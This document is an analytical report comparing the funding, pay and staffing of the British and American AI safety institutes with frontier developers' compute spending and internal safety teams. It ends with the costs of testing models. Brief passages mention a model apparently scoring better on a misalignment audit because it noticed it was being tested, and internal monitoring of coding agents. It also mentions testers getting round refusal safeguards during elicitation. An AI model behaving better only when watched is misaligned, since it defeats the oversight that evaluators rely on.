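| Anthropic's development compute, third quarter of 2026, if two thirds of the total | $27 billion a year | 0.3%, or 29 hours | 0.04%, or 3 hours |
| Anthropic's compute and infrastructure, third quarter of 2026 | $40 billion a year | 0.2%, or 19 hours | 0.03%, or 2 hours |
| OpenAI's compute, 2026 | $50 billion | 0.2%, or 15 hours | 0.02%, or under 2 hours |
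| Anthropic's operating expenses, third quarter of 2026 | $70 billion a year | 0.1%, or 11 hours | 0.01%, or just over an hour |

Epoch AI, citing press reports, puts Anthropic's 2025 spending at $4.1 billion on training and another $2.7 billion on running models for users. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI's president testified that the company would spend $50 billion on computing in 2026, about three times its 2025 total.

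The bottom row is included because an institute's budget pays for staff and a computing bill does not. Cottier and colleagues found that research staff accounted for 29% to 49% of the full development cost of four models, including the shares they received. Comparing an institute's whole budget with a developer's computing bill therefore makes the institute look better funded, relative to the developer, than it is. Total operating expenses include staff, but they also include sales, administration and, in Anthropic's case, $2 billion of charges in the quarter for matching its employees' charitable donations. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, gives the quarterly total as $17.5 billion.

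The choice of row affects the results much more than any plausible change to the public budgets. UK AISI's planned 2026–27 budget of £60 million ($80 million) would equal half the cost of the $160 million run and 17 to 18 hours of Anthropic's bill. If the Treasury's extra money brought the budget to £90 million ($120 million), it would equal three quarters of the run's cost and 26 hours of the bill. The $27 million requested for CAISSI would equal 17% of the run's cost and 6 hours of the bill. The £66 million figure excludes UK AISI's access to public supercomputers, which would improve its position on every row by an unknown amount.

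Anthropic has committed to spend $895.4 billion, nearly all of it on computing and infrastructure, but that figure doesn't belong in the table. Rijo describes it as a commitment covering the next two decades. Comparing it with UK AISI's annual budget, which is about 0.01% of the total, would set one year's budget against twenty years of spending. Spread evenly, the commitments come to about $45 billion a year, not much more than the company already spends.

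### Which denominator is right?

Britain's funding for its institute can look generous compared with the cost of a single training run, or small compared with Anthropic's total costs. Both comparisons are arithmetically correct. The better basis for comparison is a cost that rises as the institute's job gets harder, and the cost of a single training run tracks that difficulty poorly.

If better algorithms cut the cost of training a given model by 90%, from $160 million to $16 million, UK AISI's budget would go from covering half a training run to covering more than five, without the institute gaining any staff. Its job would also become harder, because many more companies could afford to build such a model. Something like this is already happening, if Kaplan is right about the importance of algorithms. Anthropic has been asking since June 2026 for the legal threshold on large developers to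 drop to 10^25 FLOP, according to 机器之心. Denain and Wu argue that if most development spending goes on finding out what works, a company that can learn this from the leaders can reach the same result for a fraction of the price.

A company's total computing bill, by contrast, overstates how much testing an institute needs to do. The bill rises when more people use the same model, but a model with twice as many users isn't twice as hard to test for chemical-weapons knowledge. More users do create more opportunities for misuse, and an institute might reasonably want to study how people use a model after release, but that extra work needn't grow in proportion to the bill.

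Development compute is the best of the three measures because it includes spending on models that a company uses internally without releasing, which an institute may also need to examine. On this measure, UK AISI's annual budget was worth about eight days of Anthropic's 2025 spending and about 29 hours at the rate of the third quarter of 2026. Anthropic was paying more for some of its chips by then, so the fall overstates the growth in its computing, but higher prices can plausibly explain only a small part of the fall. If Anthropic's spending kept growing by four times a year while the British budget stayed at £60 million, the 29 hours would shrink to between six and seven by the autumn of 2027.

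An institute can test a finished model without paying what the developer paid to build it, so these figures don't show that the institute needs a budget several times larger. The cost of testing depends mostly on how many tests the institute runs and how much skilled work each one needs, and no ratio in the table measures either. The objection is therefore right that these ratios can't show whether an institute can test one finished model properly.

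This argument is weaker when applied to everything an institute has to examine over a year. Anthropic's charts show five Claude models released between April and November 2026, and three internal models from August, September and November that it had not released by early December. The strongest internal model scored well above anything the company sold. An institute would need a larger budget to examine all eight than to examine two, even if each test was cheap. The number of models won't grow as fast as developers' spending, because much of the money goes into larger experiments, but each additional model gives the institute more to do.

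The objection fails for some of the research, as an example in Kaplan's article shows. Anthropic put four models of different sizes through the same later training and then audited them automatically for misaligned behaviour. The smallest, Claude Haiku 5.5, scored 3.19 and the largest, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 2.67, where lower is better. Kaplan takes this as early evidence that stronger base models respond better to safety training, and uses it to argue against limits that would restrict only the first stage of training. Anthropic has a commercial interest in that conclusion. Kaplan concedes that the largest model was the most likely to notice it was being tested, which could have improved its score.

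An outside body could repeat the audits on the finished models at modest cost. To find out whether the stronger base model caused the better behaviour, it would have to train several models that differed in the strength of the base model and little else. It could do this with small models for a few million dollars or less, and might learn something useful. On the assumptions of the worked example, four models trained with 10^25 FLOP each would cost $64 million, which is nearly three quarters of UK AISI's 2025–26 budget and more than six times CAISI's. Training costs therefore limit how public institutes can study the effect of training on a frontier model's behaviour. They have to use smaller models, get access to the developer's own experiments, or rely on what the developer reports.

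Developers' spending also raises the prices institutes pay for computing. Both rent the same chips, and a company prepared to pay extra for $5 billion of computing in a single quarter raises the price for everyone who needs chips at short notice. Public supercomputers protect UK AISI from some of these increases, but it has no similar protection when it competes with the same companies for staff.

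## What do the institutes pay compared with the developers, and whom can they hire?

UK AISI pays staff below senior leadership at most £145,000 ($193,000) a year. In 2025 the average salary at OpenAI's British subsidiary was about £794,000 ($1.06 million), more than five times that maximum, or about fourteen times with shares included. American federal pay can reach around $250,000, but CAISI has much less money for salaries than UK AISI. UK AISI has still hired people who could have earned far more at a developer, helped by exemptions from civil service rules and the appeal of the work.

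### British pay by level

UK AISI pays more than normal civil service rates by adding a technical allowance to the base salary. At the top level, the allowance is almost half of the total. The levels below come from the AI Security Institute's *Technical Programme Manager, Cyber & Autonomous Systems*, a job advert with a deadline of 30 August 2026. The pension column applies the advertised employer contribution, 28.97%, to the base salary alone.

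| Level | Salary | In US dollars | Technical allowance within the salary | Employer's pension contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | £65,000–£75,000 | $86,000–$100,000 | £25,150–£35,150 | £11,500 |
| 4 | £85,000–£95,000 | $113,000–$126,000 | £37,645–£47,645 | £13,700 |
| 5 | £105,000–£115,000 | $140,000–$153,000 | £43,380–£53,380 | £17,900 |
| 6 | £125,000–£135,000 | $166,000–$180,000 | £50,395–£60,395 | £21,600 |
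| 7 | £145,000 | $193,000 | £70,395 | £21,600 |

Someone at Level 7 therefore costs the institute about £167,000 ($222,000) a year in salary and pension, before payroll taxes.

The maximum salary has not risen recently. An earlier advert for a research scientist, copied in IT Jobs Watch's *Research Scientist- Strategic Awareness*, also offered £145,000 at Level 7, but with a base salary of £68,770. The institute has since raised the base to £74,605 and cut the allowance by the same £5,835, which adds about £1,700 a year to the pension at the current contribution rate.

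### American pay and the "critical technical experts"

Federal pay scales top out at around $250,000, according to *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government*, a brief from the America First Policy Institute, a conservative think tank. The brief calls this a fraction of what companies offer even AI specialists of median ability.

Most of CAISI's staff probably earn well below the pay ceiling. NIST's 2027 request includes about $204,000 in pay and benefits for each new full-time employee, so the average salary would be lower than that.

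A bill in the House of Representatives, H.R. 9363, would let the center pay a few people more. Under the House Science Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9363* (2026), the Commerce Secretary could hire scientists, engineers and other professionals as "critical technical experts" without following the usual federal rules on appointments and pay grades. Their basic pay could go up to the Vice President's salary, which is under $300,000. The Secretary could appoint no more than 15 people this way. The limit applies to everyone appointed under the same subsection, so read literally it might also cover the center's ordinary staff, but Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) describes it as a cap on the experts.

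Fifteen experts at $300,000 would cost $4.5 million a year. That is less than a quarter of the $20 million a year the bill would authorise, but nearly half of CAISI's current budget. Jay Obernolte, the bill's Republican sponsor, proposed removing the cap and then withdrew the amendment, conceding that nobody yet knew the right number. The committee approved the bill unanimously in June 2026.

Another House bill, which would also override state AI laws, would give the center $300 million over three years and let it pay such experts above normal government limits, according to Cybersecurity Dive.

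H.R. 9363 would help CAISSI compete for staff with universities and ordinary technology companies. It would help little against frontier developers, because the maximum salary it allows is less than a third of the average at OpenAI's British subsidiary.

### What the developers pay

That subsidiary is the best comparison for UK AISI, because the two recruit in the same city and the subsidiary has to file accounts. *Staff at OpenAI's UK arm cost £2.3m each on average in 2025* (Ingham, 2026) reports that it had an average of 110 employees that year, who cost £258 million ($343 million), including £87.3 million in wages and salaries and £168 million in shares. The table divides these sums by 110 and compares the results with pay at the highest level at UK AISI.

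| Per person, per year | UK AISI, Level 7 | OpenAI's UK subsidiary, average | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salary | £145,000 ($193,000) | £794,000 ($1.06 million) | 5.5 |
| Shares | None | £1.5 million ($2.0 million) | – |
| Pension and other benefits | £21,600 ($29,000), pension only | About £25,000 ($33,000) | About 1 |
| Total | £167,000 ($222,000) | £2.3 million ($3.1 million) | 14 |

The comparison understates the pay gap in one respect, because it uses UK AISI's maximum but OpenAI's average. For someone in the middle of Level 5, on £110,000, the ratios would be about 7 for salary and 18 for total pay.

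It's less clear how well OpenAI's average represents its researchers. 凤凰网's *OpenAI伦敦分部去年人均薪酬超230万英镑，堪比英超球星* (2026), a Chinese report based on a Guardian story, says the London office also has sales, marketing and government affairs teams and pays AI researchers the most. That suggests researchers average more than £2.3 million. But a few very large awards could pull the average well above a typical researcher's pay, and "wages and salaries" in company accounts normally include bonuses. A junior safety researcher choosing between the two employers may face a much smaller gap than fourteen to one.

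The gap also changes quickly. The average package at the subsidiary was £1.1 million in 2024, so it roughly doubled in a year.

For the United States, the nearest figure comes from Anthropic's updated share prospectus. *Anthropic’s employee bill hit $1.7 billion in one quarter* (Kabir, 2026) puts the company's average compensation cost at $106,920 per employee per month in the third quarter of 2026. That is $1.28 million a year, about six times what NIST planned to spend on each new employee at CAISSI. The $1.7 billion total and the monthly average imply a workforce of about 5,300, so the average covers every kind of job at the company and is a poor guide to what a particular researcher earns.

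Shares are worth counting as pay even though those in a private company can be hard to sell. Staff at OpenAI and Anthropic had sold about $14 billion of theirs by June 2026, according to Wilson (2026), in *AI liquidity*. Accounting rules generally value a share award on the day the company grants it, so when the share price rises, the employee gains more than the accounts record. The tables therefore probably understate what people who joined these two companies a few years ago gave up, or would have to give up, to work for a government.

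The largest individual offers are outliers and a poor basis for judging public pay. Meta reportedly recruited one researcher with a package worth more than $1 billion, enough to cover UK AISI's 2025–26 budget for more than eleven years. The researcher left after a year. Such packages usually pay out over several years, and someone who leaves early may forfeit much of the money. No plausible public pay scale could compete with these offers, but an institute can test models well without the few people who get them.

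### How many researchers could each budget employ?

Suppose an institute spends half its budget on researchers' pay and the rest on costs such as computing, support staff, grants and buildings. UK AISI would have £33 million ($44 million) of its £66 million for researchers, and CAISSI would have $5 million of its $10 million. The table leaves out payroll taxes and rounds headcounts down to whole numbers.

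| Pay per researcher | UK AISI | CAISSI |
|---|---|---|
| UK AISI's Level 7, with pension: $222,000 | 198 | 22 |
| CAISSI's planned average for new staff, with benefits: $204,000 | 215 | 24 |
| OpenAI's UK average, salary only: $1.06 million | 41 | 4 |
| Anthropic's average, total: $1.28 million | 34 | 3 |
| OpenAI's UK average, total: $3.1 million | 14 | 1 |

Half the budget is an assumed share for researchers, and it is probably too high for CAISI. If pay took the same share as in NIST's requested increase, $10 million would cover about 15 people. If Congress granted the full $27 million and half of it went on researchers, the center could employ 66 people at its planned pay, or 10 at Anthropic's average.

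UK AISI has a little over 100 technical staff, about half as many as the first row allows. The institute could spread the £33 million over 100 researchers at £330,000 ($439,000) each, nearly twice what its most expensive Level 7 employee costs now. Each researcher's total pay would still be about a seventh of OpenAI's British average. To match that average for 100 people, the institute would need about £235 million ($312 million) a year for pay alone.

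The ceiling on individual pay limits UK AISI's hiring more than its budget does. A moderate pay rise might persuade some candidates who have a mortgage or children and can't quite manage on £145,000, and the institute could probably afford it for a few dozen people. CAISSI, by contrast, could not pay even five researchers OpenAI's British average salary without cutting into the half of its budget reserved for other costs.

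### How the institutes recruit anyway

British law normally requires the civil service to appoint people on merit after a fair and open competition. That takes time, but UK AISI's candidates expect to start work about a week after applying, according to the Civil Service Commission's *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* (2026). The Commission, which regulates civil service hiring, can allow exceptions when the needs of the service justify them.

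In 2024 the institute asked the Commission for help, and the two piloted what the Commission calls "class approvals", which let the institute hire a small number of people without a full competition. In return, the institute had to keep to agreed types of role and give candidates several technical and behavioural interviews. The institute reported back regularly. The Commission later raised the number of exceptions available to the department and has since extended the method to other organisations.

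Gould (2025) says in *Civil Servants*, a minister's written answer to Parliament, that the exemption lets departments bring in specialists without competition for up to two years to meet an urgent need. The institute has used exceptions for some of its most important posts. The Civil Service Commission's *Class Bulk Appointees April September 2025* (2025) lists a Head of Testing, approved in April 2025 for 24 months, and a Head of Alignment.

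Hiring can still be slow despite the exemption. The August 2026 advert lists a take-home test and four interviews. The successful candidate then needs a security clearance, which normally requires having lived in Britain for the past five years. The earlier research advert specified at least two years. Either residence requirement could exclude or delay many researchers in California, even though the institute says it may be able to hire people of any nationality.

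The institute mainly offers recruits benefits other than money. It advertises access to several models before their release, plenty of computing power, freedom to publish, research without pressure to make a product, and direct lines to the Prime Minister's office. A developer can easily match the computing power, but it can't let staff examine its competitors' unreleased models or advise a government on all of them.

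This has persuaded some people with better-paid alternatives. The New York Times reported that many of the institute's staff had given up multimillion-dollar pay packages at AI companies for what some of them called a government "tour of duty". Xander Davies, a 25-year-old American who leads a team that tries to break models' safeguards, joined after Harvard instead of taking a technology job in San Francisco. Others came from universities and the intelligence agencies, where £145,000 would be a very good salary.

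High pay at the companies may even help the institute a little, because someone who has already sold a few million dollars of shares can afford two years on a public salary. The hardest people to recruit are probably those in mid-career who haven't made that money yet but expect to soon.

American officials want to recruit in a similar way. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told a House committee in July 2026 that it was hard to hire testers who could easily earn more in the private sector. FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers* reports that he wanted the center to bring in talented people for "tours of duty", which he said would take more resources.

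*Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) says that UK AISI has succeeded in bringing leading technical people into government despite its lower salaries. Its evidence is the Civil Service Commission's article, but the Commission helped design the scheme, so the praise isn't independent. The growth to more than 100 technical staff is better evidence, although a headcount doesn't show how many first-choice candidates turned the institute down.

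### Vacancies and departures

In October 2026 the AI Security Institute listed eight openings on its recruitment site. At least four were "expressions of interest", which collect names for possible future jobs, so the institute may have had fewer than eight posts to fill immediately. That doesn't suggest a serious staff shortage for an organisation of its size.

Several of the listings were for senior posts, though, including a research director, an engineering lead for work on how AI influences people, and a lead for research on the risks of AI agents. During 2026 the institute also advertised for a Chief Research Officer. Companies probably offer their largest packages to senior researchers, so these posts may take the longest to fill. But a growing institute also needs new managers, and the adverts alone don't show whether it was expanding or replacing people who had left.

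Neither institute appears to publish a turnover rate or a count of staff who leave for developers. The Associated Press did not say where the staff who left CAISI had gone. More is known about moves from developers to the institutes, since UK AISI recruits openly from OpenAI and Google.

Short appointments cause some turnover. If everyone in a team were on a two-year term with staggered start dates, the team would lose half its members each year. Only some of the institute's staff were hired by exception, and the institute can keep people longer if they win a permanent post in an open competition. Still, a Head of Testing whose approval runs out after 24 months will spend part of that time learning the job and part handing it over. Cavanaugh and Camilleri call the technical staff the institute's most critical asset and warn against overstretching them.

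### Shares and future jobs

People who have worked at a frontier developer know how its models are built and where problems tend to go unnoticed, but they may also own its shares. At OpenAI's British subsidiary, one year's average share award was worth more than ten years' salary at UK AISI's top level. An evaluator who kept such a holding would have far more money at stake in the company's success than in the public job.

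Ian Hogarth, the technology investor who co-founded the institute and now chairs it, invested early in Anthropic. He sold his stake after he joined the institute to avoid a conflict of interest. Anthropic was worth about $4 billion at the start of 2023, and by May 2026 a valuation of $900 billion seemed possible. A stake worth $100,000 at the first valuation would have been worth up to $22.5 million at the second, less any dilution from new shares. Hogarth told The New York Times that the choice was expensive but right.

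After the sale, the chair no longer stood to gain from favourable results for Anthropic's models. Few people can afford to do the same, and requiring everyone to sell would put off some of the candidates an institute most wants. The America First Policy Institute lists divestment rules, pay caps and slow hiring among the things that make the government uncompetitive. It is probably right that divestment rules hurt recruitment. But the case for public testing is that companies shouldn't check their own work, and a tester who holds a developer's shares weakens it.

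Institutes could let staff keep their shares in a developer if they stay out of any work on its models. This might be enough in a large organisation. It would work badly at CAISSI, which may have only a few dozen staff and would lose a scarce specialist whenever that developer had a model to test. It would also do little about conflicts of interest in testing rivals' models, because a harsh report on one developer's model can help the others.

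Selling shares doesn't remove the conflict of interest created by future jobs. An evaluator on a two-year term may be testing a model made by a likely next employer, and could be tempted to go easy on it. This temptation may be weaker than it seems, because finding a serious flaw is good evidence of skill, and developers hire people who can do it. UK AISI also reports flaws to the company, which can then try to fix them before they do any harm. The temptation is more worrying when a finding would delay a release or publicly embarrass the company, because the developer then has less reason to be grateful.

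Staff loans raise the problem more directly. H.R. 9363 would require regular reports on gaps in the center's workforce, with recommendations that could include temporary assignments from outside government. A person on loan from a developer would expect to return to it and might stay on its payroll while away. The bill would also allow staff exchanges with similar institutes in friendly countries, which carry much less of this risk but only move existing public experts between institutes.

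A waiting period before evaluators could join a company whose models they had tested would reduce the conflict of interest over future jobs. It would also make a two-year post much less attractive, because evaluators would leave a modest salary and then be barred from some of the best-paying employers in the field. An institute could partly make up for this by paying people during the wait. At UK AISI's top level, six months' salary would cost £72,500 ($96,000) for each person who left. UK AISI could probably afford that, but CAISSI might find it hard.

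## How large are the developers' own safety teams?

No frontier developer publishes an audited count of its safety staff. The best-known estimate, from March 2026, is that OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI had about 373 safety staff between them, or 3.4% of their combined workforce. Roughly 200 of them worked at OpenAI, about twice the number of technical staff at UK AISI, and two or three worked at xAI. Even less is known about how much computing power these teams get.

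### Why there is no reliable count

"Safety" covers several kinds of job. A company may count content moderators, who deal with rule-breaking users, and security engineers, who try to stop outsiders from stealing the model, as well as people who work on alignment, dangerous-capability testing and safeguards. A company that counts all of these people can honestly report a much larger team than one that counts only alignment researchers.

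The people who train the models are the hardest to classify. Much of a model's later training rewards answers that people prefer, which makes the model more helpful and also teaches it to refuse dangerous requests. An engineer who works on this could reasonably count as safety staff, product staff or half of each. Company accounts have no standard category for safety work, so audits don't settle how to count these engineers.

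The most systematic attempt to count safety staff is a survey for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a report card on AI companies that the nonprofit issues about twice a year. The institute asks each company how many full-time technical staff work in teams focused mainly on safety research. Companies are supposed to count each person once, under their main team, and to separate immediate product safety from longer-term research.

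Few developers give a number. In the July 2026 edition, OpenAI listed eight areas of work, Anthropic named several teams and Meta named two, all without headcounts. Google DeepMind returned the survey, but its published answers include nothing on this question. xAI didn't return the survey. Only Z.ai gave a figure, "10+".

Z.ai's answers over time show how hard such figures can be to interpret. In July 2025 the company, then called Zhipu AI, said the number was confidential, according to the summer edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025). The winter edition of the index (2025) reported 20 to 30 people in the company's evaluation, safety and post-training teams. The "10+" people it reported in July 2026 were in a "Safety Center" that works on product safety. Z.ai may have cut its safety staff by half or just stopped counting the people who train its models.

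### The available numbers

The estimate of 373 comes from a newspaper column, *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t* (Olson, 2026), which calls it rough. The table takes Olson's figures second-hand from Mentat's *Safety's rounding error*, an anonymous summary of the column, which notes that Olson did not disclose a method. The two 2025 estimates for OpenAI and Google DeepMind are from *AI safety field growth analysis 2025*, a survey of organisations that do technical safety research. The remaining rows use the companies' own answers to the Future of Life Institute.

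| Company | Date | Safety staff | What the number covers | Share of all staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI | March 2026 | About 373 | Full-time safety work, not defined further | 3.4% |
| OpenAI | About March 2026 | About 200 | Not defined | 4% to 5%, if it had 4,000 to 5,000 employees |
| OpenAI | 2025 | 15 | Full-time technical safety research | Unknown |
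| Google DeepMind | 2025 | 30 | Full-time technical safety research | Unknown |
| Anthropic | July 2026 | No number given | Alignment, interpretability, red-teaming and safeguards teams, among others | Unknown |
| Meta | July 2026 | No number given | One team for preparedness, red-teaming and alignment, and one for AI security | Unknown |
| xAI | July 2025 | 4 | Three safety engineers and one person on product safety | Unknown |
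| Z.ai | July 2026 | "10+" | Product safety | Unknown |

The two estimates for OpenAI, 15 and 200, are too far apart for a few months of hiring to explain. The lower one is probably a serious undercount. The survey it comes from also gives 15 for the research group of a single academic, David Krueger. The survey counts only people who work on technical safety full-time, and it estimates the size of some teams from their published research agendas and papers. This method misses staff who test unreleased models or build safeguards and seldom publish. The 200, however, could include people whose work has little to do with the risks that safety institutes study.

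Olson's total gives a rough upper limit for Anthropic. If OpenAI had 200 of the 373 and xAI had three, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had about 170 between them. Even if all 170 had worked at Anthropic, they would have been less than 6% of a workforce of 3,000. That seems low for a company that says it started as a safety research lab, so Olson may have used a narrow definition or missed people whose job titles don't mention safety.

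The size of the whole workforce is uncertain too. In May 2026, Palazzolo reported that Anthropic had about 3,000 employees, in an organisation chart for the news site The Information (*Anthropic*). The pay figures in the company's share prospectus imply an average of about 5,300 for July to September. Anthropic was hiring quickly, but the May figure may also have been out of date. Epoch AI warns that a reported staff count can be months old, and treats its own totals for Anthropic and OpenAI as estimates. Press coverage of the prospectus has not given a number for safety staff.

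A falling share doesn't have to mean that a company is neglecting safety. Pasricha reports in *The Hiring Boom at AI Companies* that Anthropic grew from 85 people to 300 during 2023. If a fifth of those 300 had worked on safety, the team would have had 60 people, and it would now need 1,060 to keep the same share of 5,300 employees. Many of the new employees sell or support products, so safety staff as a share of research staff would be a better measure of a company's priorities. The developers don't appear to publish that figure either.

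Published research offers another way to estimate the share. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* (2026) used a language model to classify the titles of 59 OpenAI blog posts, 86 Anthropic posts and 233 Google DeepMind papers. The safety share fell steadily at Anthropic, rose at OpenAI and may have risen slightly at Google DeepMind. The article acknowledges that Anthropic's safety research may not have shrunk, because the company may only be publishing more about its products. The method also counts a short post the same as a year's research, so it can't replace a headcount.

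### The promise of a fifth of OpenAI's computing power

Safety researchers need computing power because some of their experiments involve training several versions of a model. A large team with little computing power can't do much of this work, so headcount alone can overstate a company's safety effort.

In July 2023 OpenAI announced a "superalignment" team, led by its chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, and its head of alignment, Jan Leike. The team had four years to work out how to control AI systems much more capable than people. OpenAI promised to devote 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to the problem over those four years. The team planned to build an AI system about as good at alignment research as a person, then use large amounts of computing power to scale up its work.

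The promise covered a fifth of the computing power OpenAI had secured by July 2023 and nothing it bought later, so the team's share would shrink as the company bought more. If OpenAI's total computing power then tripled every year, roughly as fast as its spending on computing has grown, the team would have had 6.7% of the total after one year, 2.2% after two and 0.7% after three, even with the full promised amount available throughout.

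The team apparently never got the full amount. Sutskever and Leike left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team and moved its remaining members into other research groups. Leike wrote that the team had sometimes struggled for computing power and that safety had become a lower priority than products. Fortune reported the same month, citing people familiar with the matter, that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for chips and had never come close to providing 20%. The company had not published a schedule or a way of measuring the share, so outsiders could not check whether it was keeping its promise.

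More than a year later, in July 2025, the Future of Life Institute was still advising OpenAI to rebuild the safety capacity it had lost. But OpenAI did not stop working on safety. The eight areas it listed in 2026 include testing for dangerous capabilities, overseeing and controlling models, and "Automating Alignment", which sounds close to the superalignment team's original plan.

No developer appears to disclose what share of its computing now goes to safety. The public measure of computing use that Anthropic proposed in September would show this only if it separated safety research from other research. If OpenAI spends $50 billion on computing in 2026, even 1% of that would be $500 million, more than five times UK AISI's budget for 2025–26.

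Counting the computing used for safety would raise the same problems of definition as counting safety staff. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that it uses one of its most capable reasoning models to monitor its internal coding agents, AI systems that write software with little supervision. The monitor reads whole conversations, including the agents' reasoning, and alerts staff to actions that may go against a user's intentions or company policy. OpenAI could count this computing as safety spending or as a cost of writing software.

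The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit linked to the company, has since committed $25 billion to health and "AI resilience", and in March 2026 it promised to invest at least $1 billion of this within a year. Some of the money is for independent testing and safety research, but some is for medicine, so the commitment cannot replace a published budget for the in-house safety team.

### The institutes and independent evaluators

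UK AISI has more than 100 technical staff, about half of OpenAI's estimated 200 safety staff and more than a quarter of the 373 at the four companies. CAISI probably has between 16 and 32 staff of all kinds. OpenAI's planned computing bill for 2026 is more than 500 times UK AISI's budget, so the gap between the two is much smaller in staff than in money.

That comparison overstates the institute's capacity, because UK AISI has to follow several developers. If it split 100 people evenly among five companies, each would get 20, a tenth of OpenAI's team. The institute doesn't have to divide its staff this way, because once it has built a test of chemical-weapons knowledge, it can reuse most of it on another company's model. But its staff also do research that isn't tied to any one model, so fewer than 100 are available for testing. The ratio of OpenAI's safety staff to the institute staff available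 to follow the company is probably between two to one and ten to one, if the estimate of 200 is about right.

xAI, by contrast, reported four people working on safety in July 2025, and UK AISI has at least 25 times as many technical staff. A year later the Future of Life Institute found no evidence of a meaningful safety team at xAI. Outside testing matters more for such a company, because there may be little internal work to check. The results are also harder to act on, because the company has few people who could fix the problems testers find.

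Independent evaluators add some capacity, though how much is unclear. METR, an American nonprofit, measures how well AI systems carry out long tasks on their own, and Apollo Research, founded in London, tests whether models deceive their users. Reliable current headcounts for either are hard to find, but both were small in 2025, probably with no more than a few dozen people each, so UK AISI may well have more technical staff than the two combined. OpenAI also named SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks, and the security company Irregular among its outside evaluators. These organisations often examine the same few models, so adding up their staff would overstate how many models they could cover.

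### What outside testers cannot see

An in-house researcher can do things that an equally skilled outsider can't, because developers can give their own staff the training data, the model's weights (the numbers adjusted during training) and models used only inside the company. A researcher with the weights can look for the internal processes behind a dangerous answer. If they also have the training data, they can check whether the model learned to give that answer from particular examples, then remove those examples and retrain it.

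Outside evaluators usually get much less access. The Future of Life Institute asked companies about the highest level of access they had given outside evaluators before a release. OpenAI and Meta said they had provided versions without the usual training to refuse harmful requests, and Google DeepMind said it had turned off safety filters for Gemini 3.1 Pro. None of the three reported giving direct access to the model's weights or internal activity. Two companies said the longest continuous period of access was more than two weeks but no more than three.

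OpenAI said that outside testers finished their work only after it had deployed the model widely among its own employees. By then, its safety team could have known about a problem for weeks, and internal use could already have caused harm.

An institute as large as OpenAI's safety team would still know less than that team about OpenAI's models. More staff could run more tests and study the results more carefully, but they couldn't trace a behaviour to training data they weren't allowed to see. To explain why a model behaves as it does, an institute might gain more from better access than from another hundred employees.

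In-house teams have a conflict of interest because they work for the company whose product they are judging, and many of their members hold shares in it. Managers can also reassign them, as OpenAI did in 2024. Public testers can't replace these teams, but they can check some of their conclusions with fewer people. For example, twenty people could repeat the most important tests behind a company's safety claims even if two hundred had run the originals.

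### When AI does part of the research

All these comparisons assume that a researcher at an institute gets about as much done as one at a company. That was never quite true, and it is becoming less true as AI systems write code, run experiments and analyse results. How much these systems help depends on how good the models are and how many copies a researcher can run. Developers have an advantage in both because they can use models they haven't released and own or rent far more chips than institutes do.

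Headcounts don't show how much AI increases each researcher's output. Suppose OpenAI has 200 safety researchers and AI doubles their output, while UK AISI has 100 and AI raises theirs by half. OpenAI's team would then do the work of 400 people and UK AISI's the work of 150, so the ratio would rise from 2:1 to about 2.7:1 without either side hiring anyone. These multipliers are invented, and UK AISI's early access to models and its use of public supercomputers should narrow the difference.

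AI could also widen the gap between safety research and other research inside a company. *AI #194*, an issue of a weekly newsletter (Mowshowitz, 2026), covered both a METR report on the acceleration of AI research and a finding that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra underperforms on safety research tasks. If models help less with safety research than with making the next model more capable, a safety team could fall behind even if it kept the same share of staff and computing.

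People also have to check what the models produce. A failed experiment is often obvious, but a safety test that misses a dangerous behaviour can look the same as a test of a safe model. Such a miss is more likely when the model doing the research is similar to the one under test, because both may have the same blind spots. A company can add copies of a model much faster than it can hire people who would notice these mistakes.

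## What does it cost to test a frontier model?

Testing one model for one kind of risk might cost from about $46,000 to $600,000, depending mainly on how many people work on the test and how long the AI agents are allowed to run. An institute that tested every important release, and paid for the research and facilities behind the tests, might need $12 million to $194 million a year. No institute publishes what a test costs, so these figures are illustrative. They are calculated from published durations, pay and computing prices, and rely on several assumptions.

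### Agreeing access and building the tasks

A pre-deployment test starts with an agreement on which version of the model the institute will see, for how long, and what it may publish. Nearly all the cost of this step is staff time for managers, lawyers and security staff. A model can need more than one round of tests. Anthropic gave UK AISI two successive versions of Claude Mythos Preview, a model it announced in April 2026, according to *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026).

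The institute then has to decide how deeply to test. UK AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, published in October 2024, describes three tiers. The lightest uses automated tests that run in a few days, or one to two weeks including quality checks and a report. Worrying results lead to another one to two weeks of manual testing, including some probing by experts. A big jump in capability leads to several weeks of intensive testing, which can include trials with human volunteers. UK AISI called this an ideal it was working towards and did not say how many people each tier takes.

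Labor is also the main cost of building tasks. Staff first work out how a model could contribute to a particular kind of harm, which often requires secret information and therefore staff with security clearance. Some of these harms are too dangerous to test directly, so they design safer stand-in tasks and check with specialists that success at them is evidence about the real harm. They also have people or older models attempt the tasks, because a score is hard to interpret without a comparison.

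The AI Security Institute said at the end of its first year that its sets of tests had taken thousands of hours to build. If that meant 5,000 hours, it would be about three years' work for one person, or $680,000 at the institute's top rate of $222,000 a year with pension. (This assumes 44 working weeks of 37 hours.)

Institutes can sometimes use tests that others have paid for. An industry-backed fund supported the Virology Capabilities Test, according to *Latest from the FMF* by the Frontier Model Forum, a body that frontier developers set up to work on safety. The test has 322 questions about practical problems in virus research, many with original photographs, and its makers offer it to regulators.

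### Getting the model to show its full ability

A low score may mean that a model can't do a task, or that the testers didn't bring out what it can do. To avoid the second problem, testers try different instructions, give the model software tools, train it further on similar tasks, or get round the safeguards that make it refuse. This work, called elicitation, takes skilled people, but computing is a growing part of the cost because models often do better if they can work for longer.

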